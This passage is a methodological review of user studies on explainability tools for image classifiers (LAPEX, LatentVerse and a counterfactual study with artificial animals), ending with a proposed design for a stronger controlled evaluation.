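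A third interface could help separate these explanations. LAPEX lets users switch off its generative features, so one group could use the same VAE plot without them. Comparing that group with users of the full tool would show what the generated images add. Another group could use a t-SNE plot of the VAE's latent vectors, which would help separate the effect of the projection from that of the vectors.

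### Trust in a region with no data

The trust task used three regions: one with no real images, one with several overlapping classes, and one with a single clear class. With LAPEX, five people who had trusted the overlapping region more than the empty one reversed that ranking, and four did the same with the single-class region. Most of them had used the grid, which filled the empty region with images that the classifier labelled confidently.

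The interface did label these images as generated, but only in help text that appeared when people pointed at a question mark. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated images visibly and showing how far each one is from the nearest real example. They didn't test whether this would prevent the shift.

The task also had no correct answer, because a classifier may well be right about a clear generated digit even if no real digit is encoded nearby. Since people switched datasets between interfaces, differences between the regions may explain some of the changes. The result is good evidence that generated images can influence trust, but it doesn't show how often the influence is harmful. Still, it is hard to justify preferring the empty region to one full of clear real examples.

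After the study, the researchers added a view for comparing two chosen classes, because several participants had asked for one. They have not yet tested it with users.

### What opinions can establish

The web tool LatentVerse calculates standard measures of a latent space and presents them with plots and an optional summary written by a language model. In *Latent Verse*, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) asked three biomedical researchers to try the tool and rate it from 1 to 5.

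Two of the three researchers gave 5 for trusting the conclusions they reached, but all three gave only 3 for being able to trace a finding back to individual samples. One of the two who fully trusted their conclusions also gave 3 for seeing the evidence behind them. The third researcher, who rarely or never evaluates latent vectors, gave 3 for every statement except ease of use.

Their comments helped improve the tool, and a complaint from a single user can be enough to identify a fault. One person, for example, was unsure whether a plot showed clusters found by an algorithm or classes taken from the labels. Confusing the two could easily lead to a circular argument. The current version distinguishes them and lets users export the results for individual samples.

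The survey can't show whether participants' conclusions were correct, because they examined data from their own fields and nobody knew the right answers. Alafrange and colleagues fairly describe the responses as design feedback. For a stronger test, they could reuse the artificial datasets on which they checked the tool's measures, which had clear clusters, overlapping clusters or none. They could give users these datasets without saying which is which and count how often users identify the structure correctly.

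### A study with known answers

Sixt and colleagues ran a study with 240 online participants and a classifier of two imaginary animals. The animals differed in leg position, and the researchers also made colour and block shape differ between the classes. They then changed one feature at a time and measured the effect on the trained classifier's output. Changing the legs, colour or shape shifted the output in a consistent direction, while changing the background or posture did not. The researchers could therefore check participants' answers against the model's behaviour as well as the data.

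One user study compared counterfactuals with a simple baseline, a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's output. The counterfactuals came from an invertible network, whose internal features can be turned back into the exact input image. The classifier used these same features, so no separate proxy could misrepresent it. A third method showed images with highlighted regions that stood for concepts found automatically in the network. Each participant used one of the three methods and said whether each of the five image features was relevant.

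| Feature | Correct with the image grid | Correct with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.44). People using the concept method scored only 32.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. People using counterfactuals scored 84.5%, but those who looked at a grid of sorted examples did almost as well. Without that baseline, the 84.5% would have looked like strong evidence for counterfactuals.

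The counterfactuals helped people notice the colour bias, but they also led some to think that the background mattered. The background changed about a tenth as much as the animal's colour, and several participants took this small change as a sign of relevance. Even an explanation taken directly from the classifier can therefore mislead people if they can't tell how important a visible change is.

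The study has good safeguards. The researchers chose their main hypotheses and tests in advance and made participants pass comprehension questions. However, they excluded 48 of the 240 completed responses, which left mostly people who had understood the instructions. The artificial animals are also much simpler than medical images.

### Designing a better test

A stronger test of LAPEX could combine these methods. Researchers would train a classifier with a known shortcut, for example by making bags brighter than coats in the training images, and check that the classifier relies on brightness. One group of participants would see only real images sorted by the classifier's output, another would use the VAE plot without generated images, and a third would use the full tool.

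After exploring the classifier, participants would lose access to the tool and predict the labels of new real images. The classifier should be wrong about many of these images, just as half of the predictions in the radiologist study were false positives. Participants would also judge which features matter, and some of the features should be irrelevant so that calling them all relevant would not earn a high score. If participants had to explain their answers in words, the raters should not know which tool each participant had used.

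Every generated image should have a visible mark, such as a coloured border, and be shown with its nearest real example. To test whether the mark works, the researchers could show it to only half of the people using the full tool. They could include generated images that the classifier labels confidently but wrongly, and compare how often each half trusts them.

Each person should use only one tool, because someone who discovers the shortcut with one will already know it when using the next. This design requires more participants than the LAPEX study had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, a study needs about 64 people per group.
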